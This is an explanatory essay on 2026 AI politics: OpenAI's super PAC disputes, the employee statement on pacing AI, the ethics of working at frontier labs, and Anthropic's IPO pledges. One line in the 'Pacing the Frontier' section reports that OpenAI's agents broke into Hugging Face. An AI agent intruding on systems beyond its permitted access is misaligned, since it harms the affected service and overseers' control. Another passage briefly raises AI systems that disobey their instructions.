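Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published evidence that complicated OpenAI's account of the super PAC network. Nathan Leamer, who ran the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, wrote in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with the two men who ran the super PAC. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy also believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of those two men, and neither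 OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when Transformer asked.

Leading the Future said it had never received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, made every decision. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given money to Build American AI, and that Lehane was not currently involved.

Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. That would clear the company of funding the group, but it would also mean that a senior person in the network didn't distinguish between the company and its president. OpenAI's claim that it gave no money is more credible than its suggestion of complete separation, because advice on how to set up an organisation and who should lead it can shape that organisation long after the adviser leaves.

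After staff complained about the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, after it had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for the largest developers, although the group had spent millions opposing the politician who sponsored it. These endorsements could mean that OpenAI still influenced the network, or that both could see which way state politics was going. Transformer noted that either way, the shift might please OpenAI's more safety-minded employees.

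By July seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who want stricter safety rules for frontier developers. Its founders created it partly to counter the network Brockman was funding. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of the total, and Wolfe and two other researchers gave $5,000 each.

Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who was running for Congress. With his gifts to individual candidates, his political spending came to at least $428,000. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

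Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, about a hundred times as much as Guardrails Alliance. But in Bores's primary, groups in favour of safeguards spent more than $19 million to support him, compared with Leading the Future's $8.2 million, and he still narrowly lost.

Someone who objects to rich people buying influence over AI policy could object to Cerón Uribe's donations as well as Brockman's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, a total that includes donors on both sides. The employees' gifts were small by comparison and mattered mainly as testimony, because people who study AI's risks for a living were publicly opposing a founder of their own company.

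On 1 October, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the other half of the pledge. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". The next day, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gave details from OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which show that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had previewed the June statement for employees. Managers evidently considered their own staff an important audience for it.

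According to Lovely's headline, Brockman retreated because of the employees, and the donations probably wouldn't have distracted anyone if staff hadn't kept bringing them up. But OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and Bruce Freed, who heads a nonprofit that promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, had told Fearn that donations by top executives can be a serious risk to a company. The elections were also five weeks away, and Leading the Future had already had time to use the first $25 million.

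Brockman lost no authority. In August he was becoming more involved at every level of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The employees got a clearer public position and apparently kept some money out of the campaign, which is a lot for people who had no formal say in either. They didn't get an independent account of Lehane's role.

### Pacing the Frontier

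On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AI research done by AI systems), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

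The launch list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced an estimate, made that evening from LinkedIn's staff figures, of what share of each company's workforce had signed.

| Company | Share who had signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
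| Anthropic | About 10% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | About 3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2% | 10,219 | 199 |

These are small minorities, but senior people signed at a much higher rate. The senior signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

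The signers disagreed about whether AI development should slow or stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

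OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to a same-day report, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that the company hoped to help with work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI systems that improve themselves. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when ABC7 published *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

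The federal government's response has been limited. Altman said the day after the launch that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. Later, Brockman and five other technology executives signed a safety agreement with President Trump that promised independent audits and measures to stop AI from entering systems unexpectedly, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Audits could become part of a system for pacing AI, but the signers wanted an international effort, and this agreement is with American executives.

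In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI partly redirected the request to the companies, calling on them to work together on pacing.

### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

The signers cited competition as the reason people who run AI companies need a government to slow them down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both slow down. If only one does, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and the dangerous system arrives almost as soon. Each therefore keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. A promise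 to slow down doesn't solve this unless each can check that the other is keeping it.

Competition law is another obstacle. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, mentioned antitrust problems among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. Courts tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to produce less, so companies may want the government's permission before agreeing on anything.

But these arguments don't excuse companies from doing what they can alone. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement and added that he wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. OpenAI's August pause showed that a leading developer can stop briefly on its own. A short pause hurts a company far less than falling a year behind, so the signers may still be right that no company will accept a long slowdown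 by itself. Their argument is weaker if they use competition to explain why a company hasn't prepared for one.

Others suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect their own position. Mowshowitz mentioned opponents who dismissed such efforts as a pursuit of profit or the beginning of an international tyranny. The charge of regulatory capture is difficult to judge because the signers proposed no particular rule. A limit on the computing power used for training would hold back the leaders first, while expensive inspections would hurt their smaller rivals more. Tim Fist, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz cites, suggested starting with better government monitoring and stricter enforcement of chip export controls, and avoiding rules that disadvantage careful developers.

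The capture charge will be easier to test when the companies support or oppose specific laws. Anthropic's confidential October bill was a discouraging sign.

Other critics, including Lovely, thought the statement asked for too little, which would make it an easy way to look responsible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, went through it clause by clause. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but objected to the opening, in which the signers said a dramatically better future was "not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, someone would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits for commuters. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out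 of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better but thought many people would not have signed if the text had said "stop". People who disagreed about how large the danger was or when to act could still sign the vaguer text. Schulman saw the benefit as common knowledge, meaning that everyone now knows that the others are worried too and can plan accordingly. This is of some use among companies that had each been blaming the others for the race. Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, although most of them worked for companies that had endorsed the request. This suggests that signing carried a risk for some people.

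A reader of Mowshowitz's article doubted that the statement would work even if everyone meant it. The reader argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on managers, and that the US government did not want to give international bodies control over a military technology. The reader added that even the physicists who built nuclear weapons had little influence on policy when they petitioned against them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that officials know they don't understand AI well, so a credible public warning lets them do things they otherwise wouldn't risk.

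### When the employer agrees

An open letter from employees normally shows that they want something their company is not giving them. Once the company endorses the letter and its chief executive signs it, the letter shows only that the company wants the same thing or considers the request harmless. OpenAI endorsed the July statement, and Altman said the company had also helped to shape its language, so an outsider can't tell from the text what staff would have demanded if nobody from management had seen a draft.

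The personal comments are more revealing, because people wrote them separately and went well beyond the company's position. An official endorsement is also useful, because OpenAI's staff could quote it if the company later lobbied against a practical scheme for pacing AI.

Whether an action counts as pressure depends on the company as well as the employee. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's biggest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, while their president backed the other side. Anthropic's staff also supported Bores's side, but their executives agreed with them. Both groups of donors may have been equally sincere, but only the OpenAI employees risked annoying their managers.

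A letter can still be the employees' own when outsiders organise it. Someone has to build the website, verify where signers work and keep anonymous names secret. Employees may reasonably prefer an outsider for that last job, since they wouldn't want a manager to see the list. Organisers matter more if they wrote the demand, chose whom to approach or paid for the campaign, and readers should know when they did. Employees can refuse to sign, but they usually can't change the text, so a thousand people may agree to wording that hardly any of them would have chosen.

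Jasmine Wang, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, coined the term "pacing", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. She is on the launch list of "Pacing the Frontier", as is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest less than two months later.

### How long staff will be hard to replace

Mowshowitz urged employees to organise soon because he expects them to lose their leverage. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If AI systems also take over most research, a company could lose a hundred researchers and hardly slow down, and a threat to quit would matter mainly for the bad publicity. Employees whose judgement the company still needs, for instance to decide whether a model is safe to release, might keep their leverage longest.

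For now, staff have more power together than separately, and OpenAI's managers pay attention to how they react. When OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni in early October, it answered their published letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). By then, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the statement that used Wang's word. Signing had been safe because the company agreed with the statement, so employees learned little about what would happen if they objected to something the company wanted to do.

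## Is it right to work for a company you think is dangerous?

Many of the employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI kept building the systems that worried them. People in their position often say that leaving would achieve nothing, because the company would hire someone less careful. Philosophers debated this kind of reasoning decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### George and the weapons laboratory

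Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, imagined George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't too keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster.

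The older chemist is relying on the replaceability argument. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Someone will do this job whether or not George takes it.
2. The other person would do more harm in it than George would.
3. George has no other option that would do more good.
4. George should choose whatever leads to the best results, and it makes no moral difference whether he or someone else brings them about.
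5. So George should take the job.

The first three steps are claims of fact, which may be false in a real case. Williams accepts them for the sake of argument and disputes the fourth, which comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls "negative responsibility". He objects that this ignores the rival's own plans. If George refuses, the rival will do the research because he wants to, and George won't have made him do it.

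Williams also thinks it is a mistake to treat George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, which he should give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. A person may have built his life around such a commitment. If he drops it whenever the calculation changes, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams calls demanding this of him an attack on his integrity. This objection is separate from any guilt George might feel, which a utilitarian could count as one more harm, and rarely a large one.

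Williams accepted that preventing harm can sometimes matter more than keeping one's own hands clean. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but wrong about George. He suggests it may matter that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or future victims. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people whom advanced AI might harm have not been in a position to ask anyone to join OpenAI.

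Another difference is that George would be making weapons, though slowly, while a safety researcher would be trying to make a dangerous technology less dangerous. If preventing a catastrophe is her deepest commitment, taking the job may be a way of acting on it. Williams's objection applies more strongly to an engineer who fears larger models but takes a job building them because someone keener would otherwise take it.

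### How replaceable is anyone?

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the replaceability argument. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would have performed most of them, so she makes less difference than she seems to. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used the same idea to defend taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, to give the money to charity.

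80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) admitted that the organisation had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the replaceability argument and used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Todd (2012), one of the organisation's founders, had already pointed out a problem with that version in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* A replacement has to come from somewhere. If Ana turns down a job and Ben takes it, Ben leaves a post that Carla may fill, and so on. The effect of Ana's choice is the combined effect of all these moves.

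Such a chain can be a reason to take an AI job or to turn one down. When a careful researcher takes a safety post at Anthropic, the careful runner-up may go to a government institute that badly needs her. But the researcher who took the post might otherwise have worked at such an institute.

80,000 Hours now considers "someone else would do it anyway" a weak defence of harmful work. A job offer is some evidence that the person who gets it would do the job better than the next candidate, though companies don't choose perfectly. If the job is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, in which case another good applicant increases the total work they can do.

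Safety teams may be an exception, because more people want to join them than they can hire. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher who was about to join such a team, says it is unclear how much worse the next-best candidate would be. The researcher still preferred companies to be full of people who care about the risks rather than people who mainly want status.

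### A sum with invented numbers

The factual part of the argument comes down to a short sum:

Net benefit = (safety you add − safety your replacement would add) − (speed you add − speed your replacement would add) − unearned trust

"Speed" means the extra risk from developing dangerous systems sooner. "Unearned trust" means the extra risk from people worrying less about the company than they should because someone respected works there. The numbers below are invented, and one unit is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of catastrophe.

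| Who would otherwise do the job | Safety gained | Speed added | Unearned trust | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careless researcher | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 | +4 |
| A careful researcher | 10 − 9 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Nobody | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 3 | +2 |

The same person doing the same work reduces the risk in the first case and increases it in the second. With these figures, taking the job has no net effect on risk if the replacement would add 6 units of safety. An applicant therefore needs to know something about the other candidates, but she usually knows very little.

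When the replacement is careful, the result depends mostly on how much trust the researcher lends the company. An unknown researcher lends almost none, so her result would be about zero instead of −3. A famous critic of AI companies might lend far more than 3 units. She can reduce this harm by saying publicly what she thinks of her employer, if her contract allows it.

If the result is positive, even an applicant who cares only about consequences still has to compare the job with her alternatives. If she could remove 6 units of risk at a nonprofit that would otherwise leave the post empty, she should go there, because 6 is more than 4.

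### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it might go. In November 2025 he was due to start at Anthropic, helping to write the document that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he also gave an unusually bleak view of the company's business.

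He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. The best available plan, he says, is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time, under great commercial and political pressure. He believes a wiser world would not let any company try to build such AI.

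Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance. A company with leading models can study their dangerous behaviour, share what it learns, show that stricter safety practices are workable, and support regulation with some authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison can be misleading, because it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of relying on the company to do good things that would badly damage its business.

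He doesn't treat this judgement as decisive. He reasons that an employee by default strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation usually does harm. But one person's work can push in a different direction. He knows people doing safety work at organisations he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. By his reasoning, someone who thinks Anthropic is harmful could still be right to work there if the particular job did enough good. He bases the moral side of this on what he calls a reasonably strong intuition about people he knows, and he doesn't try to work out the full ethics.

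A further objection to Carlsmith's own job is that the main danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better-written instructions won't help much. He partly agrees, but replies that an obedient system can still do terrible things if its instructions are badly chosen, and that what the document says may affect how well training can make a model follow it.

Before accepting the job, he agreed with Anthropic on terms for speaking in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He will also keep the company's communications staff informed. He doesn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to object whenever he disagrees with it. He expects informal pressure as well as these formal limits, and the terms protect his general writing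 much better than his writing about Claude, the subject he will know most about.

He says he will count it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants to. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He thinks the most likely reason he would leave is that he could do more good elsewhere. He plans to avoid depending on his salary or on Anthropic's shares, because that dependence could bias him and make it harder to leave.

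Anthropic's conduct is harder to judge against these conditions, because Carlsmith named no decision by the company that would make him resign. He thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked what would have to happen before it should. The question soon became more pressing, because in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. If Carlsmith had written down a condition beforehand, he and his readers could have judged whether the withdrawal met it.

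Another reader thought the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning, and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith supports such restraint but doesn't want to rely on it alone, since a pause is useful largely because it gives people time to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks companies can help bring it about by sharing evidence of danger. The reader may still be right that Carlsmith in particular would have done more good as a public advocate. Carlsmith kept the details of his own alternatives private, so outsiders can't check that part of his reasoning.

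### Would the others slow down?

Carlsmith thinks the only kind of acceptable reason for trying to build superhuman AI now is that someone else may build it anyway. This is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to a whole company. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, defended this argument in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He began by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he would not have looked neutral even if he had worked elsewhere.

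Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling AI about as badly as it could, and he would like everyone to go more slowly. He agrees that it is wrong to take part in something like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do stopped, but he thinks the AI race is different. Many of the people in it don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and would not slow down even if others did. If Anthropic left, he expects its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his fears left, he expects progress would slow only slightly, and the industry would lose its most careful people. He thinks that would be worse on balance.

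He sees three ways in which a leading company can reduce risk. It can invent cheap safety measures that others copy, attract staff by acting responsibly so that rivals must do the same to compete for them, and tell the world what its models can do. He compares the first with a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Food companies promised to buy only cage-free eggs after fairly small protests, because the change cost them little, and he estimates that half or more kept their promises. Getting governments to act was much harder.

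The egg campaign shows that cheap reforms can spread, but its campaigners pressured companies from outside, so it doesn't show that reformers should work for them. Karnofsky would reply that somebody first has to work out which measures are cheap, and that in AI this often requires a leading model.

Events since the interview have made Karnofsky's account of the rivals look too simple. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed its employees' call for tools to pace AI, and Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. Such statements are easy to make, and OpenAI's own pauses lasted only days or weeks. A company willing to join a shared pause might also speed up if a competitor quit. Karnofsky may therefore be right that one company quitting alone would achieve little, but he may underestimate what the companies might agree to do together.

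His argument is also limited because every company in the race can say that the others would carry on without it. If they all act on that belief, each helps make it true for the rest. The argument also doesn't settle whether starting Anthropic in 2021 was a good idea.

### The case for staying out

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier AI developer, he always says no. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to make it safe. He accepts that some of their safety research is excellent, but he expects them to use any of it that also makes models more capable, and he thinks most of the rest gives them an excuse to keep going. Engineers who want a better product can even treat a test for dangerous abilities as a target.

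Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the best reply in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview from May 2026. He agreed that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but said the question was whether its benefits made up for that. Without the research, he argued, AI would still advance very fast and hardly anyone would be studying how to control it. He added that this reply fails if controlling advanced AI is impossible. He thinks much of the disagreement about these jobs comes from different estimates of the chance of doom. People who expect disaster unless everyone stops see little point in safety work at a company, while people who expect the world to cope, if imperfectly, want to improve its chances.

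Rogero also challenges the claim that a careful person is better than whoever would replace her. An engineer who says this assumes that she won't be better than the replacement at making AI more powerful, that she will noticeably improve safety, and that she could do nothing more useful outside the company. Rogero wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. His point is serious for engineers who build models, but it matters less for someone whose whole job is security or testing, because doing that work well mostly reduces the risk.

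Rogero doubts that staff can steer a company from within, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace and most of the safety-minded people who tried at OpenAI have left. He is a little more sympathetic to people who stay in order to raise the alarm. But the most sensitive information goes to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. OpenAI delayed a finished model in September 2026, which shows that researchers' objections can sometimes hold up a launch, but Rogero thinks the danger requires much more than a short delay.

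Another critic, Remmelt Ellen, worries more that safety teams make a company look careful, which helps it avoid strict rules and attract more idealistic engineers. If a team can't keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe, he would rather the company didn't have one and admitted that it was being reckless. He also complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board was recommending posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, some in IT support or product management, without warning applicants about the companies' part in the race. The organisation removed one listing and left most of the others.

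Companies seem unlikely to make that admission, and without safety staff they might well be just as reckless and less well informed. One person who replied to Ellen thought engineers would take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who worried about those risks. Safety staff can also leave a written record of their warnings, which might be valuable after an accident. Ellen answered that he would find this more convincing if such employees were already blowing the whistle, and asked when they would resist if they wouldn't do so now.

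Both men think that employees lose their independence, and 80,000 Hours also warns that their outlook can drift. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that an employee who admires a protest group may find it awkward to say so. Such a change in outlook might also be an improvement, since people who work with the newest models could know more. Carlsmith had published his main views before joining, so he and others can at least compare them with what he says later.

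### Careful people in one place

Anthropic has attracted so many safety-minded people that some of them see the concentration as a problem. Carlsmith lists several dangers. People who work together may come to think alike, and those who hope to work there, or have friends who do, may hesitate to criticise the company. If Anthropic goes wrong, a large part of the field goes wrong with it. Governments, nonprofits and rival developers also lose people who might have been more useful there. He says this concentration is one of the arguments that Anthropic does more harm than good.

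This concentration has advantages too, because researchers work better among colleagues who understand the problem, and a large group is harder for managers to ignore. Carlsmith thinks his particular work fits Anthropic much better than anywhere else. Beyond that, he says he is mostly "biting the bullet", accepting the downside without having an answer to it. This candor is useful to readers, but every new recruit could say the same while the concentration kept growing.

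### Harm and complicity

Critics of these jobs often make two accusations at once, either of which can be true without the other. One is that the employee does harm, meaning that the world is more dangerous because she took the job. The other is that she is complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for something wrong because she knowingly contributes to it.

Suppose ten people push a car off a cliff when nine would have been enough. No individual made a difference, because the other nine would have pushed it over anyway, but each of them helped. Unruh, in a doctoral thesis on the ethics of harm, argues that behaviour can count as harming either because it makes a difference or because it contributes causally. The replaceability argument considers only whether someone makes a difference. In the invented sum, the researcher contributed five units of speed, one more than her replacement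 would have. If complicity depends on what people contribute, having a replacement doesn't reduce it.

80,000 Hours thinks common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would certainly do it. Consequentialists, who think only results matter, may find this irrational. But 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which under a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Someone unsure whether consequentialism is right has reason to give complicity at least some weight.

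An employee can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own while others continue. If he is right, working there may not mean taking part in a wrong. If he is mistaken, he is still contributing to one, though his good intentions make him less to blame. Whether he is complicit therefore depends on the company's own claim that someone else would impose the risk anyway.

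What the employee contributes also matters. An engineer who plans a larger training run adds directly to the danger. One who guards a model against theft mostly protects the public, though she also helps the company stay in business.

80,000 Hours offers rough guidance for jobs that do both good and harm. From its reading of the philosophical literature, it suggests that many people would accept deliberately causing harm for a greater good only if the benefits were about 100 times larger than the harm. For harm that is a side effect, two to five times might be enough. A safety researcher whose discoveries happen to speed up AI causes harm as a side effect. Someone who spends three years making models more powerful in order to win influence is using the harm as a means, and so needs a much stronger justification. 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people who bear the harm have agreed to it,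 and they haven't in either case.

The organisation's example of a justified exception is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used them to save 1,200 Jewish workers. Few people would blame him for working with the Nazis. But he was acting in an emergency, he could see whom he was saving, and he didn't owe the regime honesty. These reasons don't apply as easily to an engineer who secretly delays his company's launches.

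### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has summed up its position in the same words since 2023: "it's complicated". The advice underneath has become more cautious.

The first version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* said that *many* roles had high potential to reduce risk. It listed shaping a company's approach to safety as one advantage, and described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety. 80,000 Hours thought that many jobs advancing AI's abilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm, but it was very unsure whether such jobs were morally permissible under its own rules about harmful work.

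The organisation revised the page in 2024, after the failed dismissal of Altman and the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team. It said that *some* roles had high potential, and it removed the chance to shape the company from its list of main advantages. Outside safety research, security and policy, it now recommends avoiding most jobs at these companies, including those in sales, design, human resources and operations, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It hasn't substantially revised the page since August 2024, so the judgements of particular companies are old.

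Much of the remaining advice is about staying able to leave, by keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. Employees should also watch for changes to their job, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other work.

In the 2026 interview, Todd suggested writing down in advance what would make you reconsider, and giving the list to friends who will hold you to it. He also told people to question their motives, because it is very convenient to discover that the most useful thing you can do is take a highly paid job at a famous company.

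Todd thinks Shlegeris's idea of having ten careful people work at a reckless company suits only a few unusual people. Most people who reject a company's mission leave within a couple of years, so he advises them to join a company whose aims they share. The advice is sensible for each person, but it sends careful people to companies where the next applicant is probably careful too.

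## Money, personal ties and the charge of a hidden network

A safety-minded person who joins Anthropic may become rich there and give much of the money away, perhaps to groups that are supposed to monitor AI companies. Some critics, many of them on the American right, see a hidden network that funds alarm about AI and then profits from it. Other critics, who want AI development to stop, think the same money has made the people who might have stopped it less willing to try.

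### The early investors

Three of effective altruism's largest funders invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply much of Coefficient Giving's money. The third was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who is now in prison for fraud.

Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic no longer benefits the movement. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake, about 8% of the company, to institutional investors in 2024, and the money was for FTX's creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the proceeds at $884 million, which seems to cover only the larger part of the sale.

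Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who has called for a congressional investigation, says the stake belongs to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Nobody else seems to have confirmed those figures. The transfer removes the couple's private motive, but whichever nonprofit holds the shares can still give away more money when Anthropic does well.

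### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table shows what the main charitable promises were worth at that price. The first three figures are rescaled from share counts and estimates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Source of the gift | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
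|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic has already put the shares into the fund |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | An estimate, and many employees can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| The founders' personal pledge | $112 billion | The founders can withdraw it |

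About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg drew attention to the cost of this matching to other shareholders.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled who will get the money or when. They also wouldn't have to give up control of the company. As Sataua explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), a founder needs to keep only 2% of his or her shares to retain a say in how the founders' 50.1% of the vote is cast.

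Nobody yet knows how much of this money will reach groups that study or criticise AI companies. Anthropic's early gifts have gone elsewhere, including $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $200 million for work on AI and jobs. Charities for the global poor and for animals also hope for a large share. But even a small share would transform a small field. One percent of what the company and its employees have set aside is about $1.4 billion, about four times the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch says Open Philanthropy has directed to AI alignment research.

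Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicts that much of the new money will pass through a few organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and that this would make them "very powerful, very quickly". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that it may grow a lot but that he doesn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

### Can the funders steer Anthropic?

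Outside funders have little formal power over Anthropic. Under the voting rules in its *Form S-1* (2026), an effective altruist who bought every share on the market still couldn't win a general vote against the founders.

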